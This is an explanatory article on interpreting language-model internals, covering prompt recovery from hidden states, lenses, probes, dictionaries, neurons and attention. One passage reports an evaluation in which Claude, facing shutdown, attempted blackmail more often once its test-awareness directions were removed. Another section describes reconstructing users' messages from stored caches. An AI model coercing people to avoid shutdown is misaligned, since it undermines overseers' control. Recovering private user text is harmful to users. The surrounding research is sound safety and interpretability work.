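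If the model's components are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so is $g$. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and a random draw of weights has zero probability of landing in such a set. One choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough to show that $g$ is not zero everywhere. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by making an attention head at the last position attend to the first token where the prompts differ. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs of them at once.

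The paper proves that training doesn't move the weights into the bad set, for any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. This is because a step can bend and stretch a region of possible weights but can't flatten it to zero volume.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers and doesn't give a minimum distance between the vectors, but real models use rounded numbers. With 16 bits per number, a vector in Gemma 3 4B can take at most $2^{40{,}960}$ values. Each token has $2^{18}$ possibilities, so there are more prompts of 2,276 tokens than possible vectors, and some of those prompts must share a vector. Nearly all prompts of that length are nonsense, though. One can also cause a collision deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

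Experiments suggest that collisions are not a practical concern. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-position vectors of 100,000 real prompts, about five billion pairs, in several models and found no two that were identical. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and found no collisions among the more than 343 billion resulting pairs per model.

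Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm SIPIT recovers a prompt from the residual vectors at every position in one layer. It works from left to right. The vector at position 1 depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that vector. With the first token known, it does the same at position 2, then at each later position. It tries at most the whole vocabulary at each position, and uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. They don't have an efficient method for recovering a prompt from the last position's vector alone, though their theorem implies that this vector is enough in principle.

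Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on the same model. Their program adjusts an artificial embedding until it produces the right final-layer vector, then looks for the nearest real tokens. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with twice as many steps and five times as many candidate tokens. Most of the errors were common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. The program can also detect its own mistakes, because after a wrong token the recomputed vectors no longer match the target, and the accumulated error ends up about ten orders of magnitude larger than in a correct recovery. On 100 of these prompts, SIPIT made no mistakes and was at least 27 times faster, so the errors came from the search and not from missing information.

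These methods start from residual vectors, but a similar comparison works with keys and values. Luo and colleagues reconstructed user messages by computing cache entries for candidate tokens and comparing them with the stored ones. In a test on 1,000 messages from real conversations, they reconstructed the messages almost exactly from a single layer, including in grouped-query models. They used the model's own weights and first calibrated the method on known inputs.

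The method requires access to the stored cache, which an ordinary user of a chat service doesn't have, and to weights that closely match the model's. When Luo and colleagues had only the base version of a fine-tuned model, the text they recovered from the first layer had a similarity to the original of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match, but text recovered from a middle layer scored only 0.26. With the weights of a different model, similarity fell below 0.1. They also propose a defence that scrambles the stored entries with secret matrices and has almost no effect on the model's accuracy.

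Once we recover the text, we can run it through the model again to get the residual stream. One layer's keys and values therefore usually determine the whole grid of residual vectors, even though no linear formula can compute any of those vectors from them. This fails if someone has interfered with the run, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did. Even in their experiment, both the altered residual vectors and the cache contained the added information.

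### Determined, linearly readable and used

We can mean three different things when we say that a vector contains some information.

A vector *determines* a fact if the fact can't change without changing the vector. If the final vector identifies the prompt, it determines every fact that follows from the prompt. This includes facts the model may not have computed, such as whether the prompt has an even number of letters.

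A fact is *linearly readable* if a fixed matrix or direction extracts it from the vector. Values are linearly readable from the normalised residual vector, since $W_V$ is such a matrix, but the residual vector isn't linearly readable from one layer's keys and values. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from internal activations. A probe for the number of letters could fail because the model never computed that number, even if the vector determines it, and we would then learn something about the model from the failure. Nikolaou and colleagues write that if a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing, which is true in the sense that the vector determines the information.

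The model *uses* information if changing it would change what the model does. The size of a component is a poor guide to this. Qasim and colleagues found that in Gemma, on average, about 70 of a head's 256 dimensions account for 90% of the total strength of the matrix that compares queries with keys. In two smaller models, they kept only half of the dimensions, which held over 95% of the strength, and at most 15% of the generated tokens matched the original. This is a harsh measure, because one changed token can alter everything after it, but the weaker dimensions clearly mattered.

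The model can also use information at one position without passing it to later positions. If part of a residual vector lies in the 512 or more directions that don't affect layer 20's keys and values, later tokens can't access it through that layer's attention. The MLP at the same position can still use it to help predict the next token, or write it in a form that affects layer 21's keys and values.

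## How is the residual stream read?

A residual vector in Gemma 3 4B is a list of 2,560 numbers, none of which has a meaning we could look up. Researchers translate the vector into something readable, such as a ranking of vocabulary tokens, the answer to a yes-or-no question, a list of learned features or an English description. Every method starts from a saved copy of the vector at one layer and position.

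### The logit lens and the tuned lens

At the top of the network, the model already turns a residual vector into token scores by normalising it and multiplying it by the unembedding. In 2020 nostalgebraist proposed doing the same with vectors from earlier layers, a method known as the logit lens:

$$\text{logit lens}(h^{(\ell)}) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\right)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding. The result is the prediction the model would make if all the later layers added nothing. The method needs no training. Researchers have since used it to follow a prediction as it develops and to find circuits, as *Steering off Course* (2025) recounts.

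An explanatory article, *J-Space* (2026), applies it to Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Around layer 15 the top tokens are ordinary continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The logit lens can misread earlier layers because only the last layers have to match the unembedding. A middle layer can store "spider" along any direction that later layers can use, and the unembedding may map that direction to unrelated tokens. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the logit lens favours certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

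In 2023, Belrose and colleagues proposed a correction called the tuned lens. For each layer, they train a matrix $A_\ell$ and a bias $b_\ell$, which convert the vector $h^{(\ell)}$ to $A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell$ before the unembedding. They train both to make the resulting prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

The tuned lens predicts the output well, but this makes it worse at showing intermediate steps. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested it on a question that Claude answers by first working out "Mars" and then "red". From 38% of the way through the network, the tuned lens ranked "red" first, and "Mars" appeared only in some layers, at lower ranks. A map trained to match the answer can predict it from early information about what kind of word is coming. In the earliest layers,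 the trained matrix left the vector almost unchanged, and the whole improvement over the logit lens came from the bias, which is the same whatever the vector contains.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. Their method measures how the output responds when the vector changes. If we add a very small vector to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the final vectors at position $t$ and all later positions shift a little, in proportion to what we added. The Jacobian is the matrix of these proportions, with a row for each number in the final vector and a column for each number in the earlier one. The lens uses its average:

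$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_{t}}\right]$$

Here $t'$ is the position where we measure the effect. The average covers every pair of positions with $t' \ge t$ in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.

Averaging over many texts separates a concept from its use in any one of them. Pushing the vector towards "spider" makes "eight" more likely in a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and might make "attic" more likely in a text about houses. In nearly every text, the push also makes the model more likely to write "spider" at some later point, so this effect remains after averaging.

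The J-lens average includes later positions, so it counts effects that travel through keys and values, the only route from one position to another. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of positions, and in 8,128 of them the target is a later token. Those pairs make up a smaller share of the average than of the count, because the residual stream carries a change directly to the token's own final vector, whereas a later token gets only what attention passes on. Still, a token can rank high in the J-lens because the model might write it twenty tokens later, while the logit lens covers only the next token.

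Gurnee and colleagues also tried measuring effects at only the same position, or at only later ones. In another variant, they held the attention weights fixed, so that effects could reach other positions only through values. The readouts stayed much the same, and fixing the weights could strengthen the resulting directions' effect on the model's output.

Computing the matrix takes one backward pass per text for each number in the final vector. For Gemma 3 4B that is 2,560 passes per text, though a program can batch them, and the result has about 6.6 million numbers per layer. A thousand texts may be more than necessary, since the J-lens beat both older lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with as few as ten. Once the matrix exists, reading a vector is cheap:

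$$\text{J-lens}(h^{(\ell)}) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell\, h^{(\ell)})\right)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. On the Gemma prompt about webs, "spiders" appears in the J-lens at layer 21, at least five layers earlier than in the logit lens. It ranks first in the J-lens from layer 22 to 24, and at layer 25 the top tokens change to "legs" and "claws".

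### Where the Jacobian lens fails

A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, but the readout applies it to the whole vector, which treats the rest of the network as one fixed matrix. This approximation is worst in the layers farthest from the output. In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the readouts are mostly noise. They become informative at about 38% of the depth, and after about 92% they switch to showing the next token.

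The noise could mean that early layers contain no concepts the model could put into words, or that the lens can't read the concepts that are there. Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence that the model itself changes at the 38% mark. Without using the lens, they replaced a country's embedding with a blend of two countries' embeddings and tracked the resulting vector through the layers. In early layers, the vector moved gradually as they changed the blend. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed near one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This doesn't rule out readable concepts in earlier layers, because a lens can fail just from being too far from its target. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers repeatedly, a lens aimed at the final state failed, but a set of lenses aimed at nearer targets worked.

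The lens can also name only concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the researcher has to notice that they belong together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives the example of "photoperiodism", which a tokenizer may split into several pieces. The list does not show how its concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a question about spiders or from a model that has confused a spider with something else. Gurnee and colleagues report that some readouts make no sense to them.

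The J-lens also leaves most of the vector unread. In the informative layers, about 25 J-lens directions are typically active above chance at one position, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variance in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the set of vectors that a few J-lens directions can build. It isn't a subspace in the usual sense, because all the directions together can span the whole stream.

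### Changing the vector to test the lens

A readout that contains "spider" may only reflect what the model is doing. To find out whether the model works with that direction, Gurnee and colleagues changed it. Each token $y$ has its own J-lens direction $v_y$, which is its row in the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. To replace a source concept $s$ with a target $t$, they put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V$ and compute how much of each the vector contains. They then exchange the two amounts:

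$$c = V^{+} h \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\left(\text{swap}(c) - c\right)$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ finds the two amounts even when the directions overlap. If the vector contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap subtracts 4 units of the spider direction and adds 4 of the ant direction. The rest of the vector stays the same.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, but after the swap it answered 6. On 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the answer for the new concept in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

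Swapping "spider" for "ant" worked in earlier layers than swapping "eight" for "six", by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to use the animal before it has the number. If the animal swap worked only because it replaced a little of "eight" in the spider direction with a little of "six", both swaps should have worked in the same layers.

Another experiment used a staged scenario in which Claude manages a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. While Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the emails, its readouts included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the J-lens directions for 28 such tokens, the share of responses that described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

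This shows that the directions influence what Sonnet does, but it is unclear how. Removing the direction for "fictional" also makes Sonnet less likely to write the word, and Sonnet reasons in writing before it acts. Its behaviour may have changed because a sentence was missing from that reasoning.

### Other researchers' results

Several groups have repeated parts of this work. Anthropic published the paper with commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. One commentary includes a replication on an open model by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports that the difference between early and late layers also appears in a model that processes images, even with a lens fitted on a single prompt.

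The most detailed replication is *JLence*, a project on GitHub that covers four Qwen and Gemma models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. One test has the model name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, while the logit lens didn't find it until layer 31. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency together, as it had in Claude. But it also changed Gemma's answer for the capital of Germany to Beijing, so it affected more than France.

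*JLence* failed to reproduce a main finding of Gurnee and colleagues, who removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position in Sonnet 4.5. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while performance on tasks such as judging sentiment barely dropped. In Gemma 2 9B, *JLence* removed a fixed set of 40 directions. Multi-step reasoning performance fell by 35.6%, but removing random directions reduced it by almost as much, 31.8%. A version that chose the directions separately for each input also didn't selectively impair reasoning in the smaller Qwen models. The effect may require a larger model, as the project suggests, or may depend on details of the procedure.

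The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens also varies. Gurnee and colleagues found a modest advantage on two-step questions and a large one on rhyme planning and multilingual prompts, and they still consider the logit lens very useful. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the two lenses on words that the model Minerva-7B suppresses in its answers. The J-lens detected more of these words in every range of layers, for example 25 against 21 in the later middle layers, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.125$).

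### Probes

Lenses produce whichever words rank highest. If we already have a question, such as whether a text is in Spanish, a probe is more direct. A researcher runs many labelled texts through the model and saves the residual vector from one layer of each. A training program then finds a direction $w$ and a bias $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the Spanish texts and close to 0 for the others. For Gemma 3 4B the probe has only 2,561 trained numbers, so it is cheap enough to run while a model serves users. A simpler version skips the training and uses the difference between the average vectors of the two groups as $w$.

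A probe is trained to detect only the property marked by its labels, and it may detect a related property instead. If most of the Spanish examples mention Madrid, the probe can learn a direction for Madrid that scores well on similar texts but fails on a Spanish recipe. Testing on texts from other sources helps expose this error, but even a reliable probe shows only that the property and the vector vary together.

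Labelled examples are still useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) built detectors for harmful text from a model's neurons, without training the detectors. They did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Superposition and sparse dictionaries

Ideally, we could list everything in a vector without choosing the questions first. We could do this by reading its 2,560 numbers one by one if each concept had its own number, but a language model needs far more than 2,560 concepts. Many researchers believe that it stores them in superposition, where each concept has its own direction, there are many more directions than dimensions, and only a few concepts are active at once.

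This works because a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost perpendicular. Suppose a residual vector is the sum of active concepts with strengths $a_i$ and directions $u_i$, all of length 1. If we measure it along the direction of concept $j$, we get

$$h \cdot u_j = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(u_i \cdot u_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other concepts. Two random directions in 2,560 dimensions typically have a dot product of magnitude about 0.02. With 25 other concepts active at strength 1, the interference is typically about $0.02 \times \sqrt{25} = 0.1$, so a concept of strength 1 is easy to detect. With 2,500 active, the interference is about 1, as large as the signal.

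A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions from the vectors alone. It is a small network that turns a residual vector into a long list of feature strengths, mostly zeros, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e) \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$, where the first term favours accurate reconstruction and the second favours using few features. The columns of $W_d$ are directions in the residual stream and together form a dictionary. A transcoder is a related network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input through sparse features. These features describe a step of the computation, and researchers use them to diagram how a model reached an answer.

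The features come without names, so a person or a language model has to look at the texts where a feature is strongest and guess what they share. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls this the slowest and least reliable stage. The dictionary also misses whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. We can't tell from common summary scores whether its features reflect something the model learned, because dictionaries trained on networks with random weights can also score well.

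A dictionary covers much more than a lens does. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the two, only a small fraction of dictionary features aligned with J-lens directions, and most of the others concerned syntax and bookkeeping. They also found that, in the middle layers, the next MLP responded up to about ten times as strongly to J-lens directions as to random ones. In the earlier middle layers, it responded even more strongly to the dictionary features most similar to J-lens directions. They infer that some of these features may be closer to the directions the model uses, since the J-lens has only one direction per token.

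### Can we read the neurons directly?

Researchers turned to dictionaries partly because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In the best-known example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons.

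In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a misreading. He had helped develop the study of individual neurons while at OpenAI. He now thinks that the neuron responded to a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to *MIT Technology Review* as relayed by *Media Monitor* (2026). Cammarata blames much of the confusion in InceptionV1's late layers on its architecture and on weak tools. When he used later architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

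For language models, the claim concerns MLP neurons. Each neuron has one fixed vector $w_i$, and its activation $a_i$ determines how much of that vector the MLP adds to the residual stream:

$$m^{(\ell)} = \sum_i a_i\, w_i$$

Neurons are natural units, unlike the individual numbers in the residual stream, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate half-neuron. He estimates that about 90% of these half-neurons have one main job.

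In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested a similar idea at Anthropic by using the J-lens to translate the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its contribution is the same in both cases, though the two uses look unrelated if we consider only when the neuron is active. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

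They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This may be why the logit lens works as often as it does. The finding is harder to reconcile with the lens's failures in early layers, unless the exceptions are mostly in those layers.

A residual vector would still be hard to read even if every neuron were easy to read. Gemma 3 4B has 136 MLP neurons for every dimension of the stream, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular, and anyone who has only their sum faces the same interference problem as before. Recording each neuron's activation before the addition avoids the problem, but this requires access to the whole forward pass.

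Even if each neuron has one job, we still have many to explain for each token, and more in larger models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, calls neurons sparse, easy to describe and predictable. It reports on a Qwen model that selects parts of its MLP for each token. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in those parts raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measures how many neurons 23 open models need if the same rise in loss is allowed. Between the smallest and the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed grew about twentyfold.

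Other researchers doubt that the new results change much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted away from trying to fully decompose models and towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring activations for misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention.

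### Descriptions in sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that produces statements such as "the writer is joking about the deadline", which none of the methods above do. It uses two more language models, both fine-tuned from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a residual vector in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a short description. The reconstructor predicts the original vector from this description alone.

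*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the reward for a vector $z$ and its reconstruction $\hat z$ as

$$r = -2\left(1 - \cos(z, \hat z)\right)$$

The reward is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, −2 if they are perpendicular and −4 if they are opposite. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is sampled text, which doesn't change smoothly with its weights. Training doesn't require anyone to supply correct descriptions. In the same study, an autoencoder trained for one model worked nearly as well on lightly fine-tuned versions of it.

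*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether the descriptions contain more information than the model can report. It uses an autoencoder trained on vectors from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. One test used English essays by writers with nine different native languages. Qwen had to identify attributes like the writer's native language from either the text or descriptions of four to eight vectors from the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. The vectors apparently contained information about the writers that Qwen didn't state when asked directly.

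However, a high reward doesn't guarantee a true description. Suppose the verbalizer describes a vector as "a complaint about a late train in Ohio", but the text never mentions Ohio. If the reconstructor ignores the word, the mistake doesn't lower the reward. If the verbalizer always writes "Ohio" for complaints, the reconstructor can learn to use the word as a code for them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the general objection that a description can be good enough to single out a vector without explaining what it represents. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that such methods can invent details.

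An activation oracle avoids part of this problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as a fine-tuned version of the model that answers questions about a vector placed in its prompt. It is trained on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden system prompt contained or which tokens came before the vector, so researchers can penalise false answers during training. They can't check its answers this way when they ask about something they don't already know.

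### Information that the model does not use

Any of these methods can find information in a vector even if the model doesn't use it. Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information by copying an activation from one run into another. Replacing a whole row of the grid always produces the other run's next prediction, so informative experiments replace less, such as one position in one layer. The swap from "spider" to "ant" is a form of patching that changes only two directions.

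Gurnee and colleagues used such swaps to compare tasks that all depend on the same fact. They gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages without naming the language, and swapped the direction for the true language with the direction for another. In another test, with eleven passages, they replaced line lengths in the forties with lengths in the sixties.

| Task | Is the fact in the J-lens readout? | Does the swap change the result? |
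|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Yes | Yes |
| Name a famous author in that language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Yes | No |
| Notice a sentence in another language | Yes | No |
| Give the length of a line | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the text with lines of the same length | No | No |

In one Spanish passage, for example, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but Sonnet still continued the passage in Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about as often during the continuation as during the other tasks. Someone with only the readouts would have wrongly concluded that Sonnet was using the "Spanish" direction to choose its language.

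In the language tests, the researchers changed only the question's tokens. They left the passage unchanged, so its keys and values could still supply everything Sonnet needed to continue in Spanish. This can't explain the line-length result, because in that test they made the swap at every position. Sonnet still broke its lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the readout, so it must have used the length in a form that the J-lens doesn't read.

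A similar experiment shows that only a small part of a probe's direction may matter. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a difference-of-averages probe for the unstated concept, such as China. They split the probe's direction into a part made of 25 J-lens directions, which held roughly 10 to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part changed the answer in 61% of cases, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. When they also held the J-lens amounts for the concept at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. The remainder had worked mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept along the J-lens directions.

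These results may not carry over to other models. When *JLence* swapped Spanish for French in Gemma 2 9B, the model named French as the language but also continued the text in French. The share of the continuation that matched the original fell from 100% to 24%.

Patching can mislead whether or not the swap changes the output. If a swap has no effect, another position or direction may have supplied the same information. If it has a large effect, the altered vector may be one the model would never produce by itself, and the layers above may respond to it in a way they never would in an ordinary run. The experiments with random directions and unrelated tokens guard against this. In Minerva-7B, for instance, intervening on the direction under test corrected 11 answers. Intervening on a random direction, an unrelated token's direction or the true token's direction corrected none, although intervening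 on the true token's direction changed the output just as much.

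## What can be read from keys, values and attention patterns?

Most methods for reading a residual vector also work on the keys and values computed from it. A probe can take any vector as input. Multiplying a value by the head's output matrix $W_O$ gives a vector in the residual stream's space, which a lens can translate into tokens. We can learn from a position's key which queries will match it, and from its value what it can pass on, but not what a later token retrieved, because that also depends on the later token's query.

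### One query and three cached positions

Suppose a text consists of three tokens: a start-of-text marker, "dogs" and "bark". At "bark", a head of dimension 4 computes the query $q = (2, 0, 2, 0)$. It takes the dot product of $q$ with each cached key, divides each result by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ and applies the softmax.

| Position | Key | Score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
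| Start marker | (3, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 0.84 | (0.2, 0, 0, 0) | (0.17, 0, 0, 0) |
| "dogs" | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.11 | (0, 3, 0, 0) | (0, 0.34, 0, 0) |
| "bark" | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.04 | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0.08, 0) |

The head's output is the sum of the last column, (0.17, 0.34, 0.08, 0). The start marker has more than seven times the weight of "dogs" but contributes half as much, because its value vector is small.

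The marker still affects the result. Without it, the weights of "dogs" and "bark" would rise to 0.73 and 0.27, and "dogs" would contribute 2.19 instead of 0.34. A position with a large weight and a tiny value adds little to the result but reduces the contribution of every other position.

With grouped-query attention, another query head can share these keys and values. If its query at "bark" is (0, 2, 0, 0), the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and the result is (0.02, 0.73, 1.33, 0). The two heads produce quite different results at the same token from the same cache entries.

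Keys affect the output only through their alignment with the query, as Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) point out in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*. The query (2, 0, 2, 0) multiplies the second and fourth numbers of every key by zero, so whatever a probe finds in those numbers does not affect this head's result for this query.

### Attention sinks

An attention map shows the weight that each position gives to every earlier one. In many maps from trained models, as in the example, a token with little meaning, usually the first, receives most of the weight. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), strong delimiters can also become sinks.

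*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average in a standard model trained for the paper, and 83% in one layer. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model, give the start marker an average weight of at least 0.8.

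The start marker, often called the sink, gets the most attention weight in almost any text, but that doesn't necessarily make it the most relevant token. Softmax weights always add up to 1, so a head can't give every position zero weight. It can come close to adding nothing, though, by putting most of its weight on a very short value vector. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, measured value vectors in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. The sink's was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than an ordinary one in the same head.

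Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that attends strongly to the previous token when it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. In their example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the start marker had the shortest.

"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" argues that models learn attention sinks because these limit how much positions mix. In its experiments, changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt had effects that spread much further through Gemma 7B's vectors when the start marker was removed. Small models trained on 128-token texts developed almost no sinks, while models trained on longer texts developed many.

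However, some sinks may carry information. *Attention Sinks* (2025) constructs a model in which tokens that attend to a separator receive a mark from its value, which can later be used to identify the tokens that came after the separator. In image models, *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) finds that some sinks have small values, while others have values of ordinary size and spread information to many positions. We should therefore check the size of weight × value, preferably after multiplying by $W_O$, before dismissing a sink.

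Some newer designs let a head add nothing without a sink. Qiu and colleagues multiply each head's result by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the current token:

$$\text{head}'_p = \text{head}_p \odot \sigma(\bar h_p W_g)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $W_g$ is a trained matrix. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. But a gated model's attention map can mislead in another way, because a head may put 90% of its weight on one token and then multiply the result by almost zero. We therefore need the gate's values as well.

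### Do attention weights explain the output?

Before large language models were common, researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In 2019 Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could often produce nearly the same prediction, and concluded that the weights don't explain it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this depends on what we mean by an explanation, and that the original weights can be meaningful even if other weights would also work. The debate was mostly about recurrent networks with one attention layer.

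An attention weight measures how strongly one head scaled a position's value, but earlier layers may have copied the information in that value from another position. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for studying attention heads, gives an example. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to "a" from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

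This head seems to connect places that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that list five cities and say they are all in one country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. Even knowing this, they found the pattern hard to recognise in ordinary text, and they think it is only part of what the head does.

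The softmax also hides moderate matches when a few positions have much higher scores. *RCSTAT* (Mahapatra, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the scores from before the softmax to trace generated text back to the parts of the prompt it came from. With only 2% of the heads, it improved accuracy by 2–3% over earlier methods. Attention can therefore be useful evidence about sources, but the heads and the measure have to be chosen with some care.

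### Which positions a head attends to and what it moves

If we leave out RoPE's rotation, we can write a head's score for positions $p$ and $j$, and what it adds to the residual stream at $p$ from $j$, in terms of the normalised residual vectors:

$$s_{pj} = \frac{\bar h_p\,(W_Q W_K^\top)\,\bar h_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \qquad \text{contribution}_{pj} = \alpha_{pj}\,\bar h_j\,(W_V W_O)$$

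Elhage and colleagues call the first computation, which uses $W_Q W_K^\top$, the query-key (QK) circuit and the second, which uses $W_V W_O$, the output-value (OV) circuit. The attention map shows only the result of the QK circuit. To explain why the head attended to a position, we need to know which information in the two residual vectors produced the high score.

Anthropic's interpretability team tried several approaches in 2025. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe the early ones in *Progress on Attention*, an informal update. They first trained a layer with many simple heads to imitate an ordinary attention layer. Some of the simple heads were interpretable, but they couldn't solve the problems with training the new layer.

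Multitoken transcoders worked better. Each feature reads information at one position, moves it using a learned combination of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes it at another. In a transcoder with 100,000 features for one layer of an 18-layer model, many features were easy to interpret. One attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Because the method takes the attention patterns from the original model, it can't show how those patterns arise.

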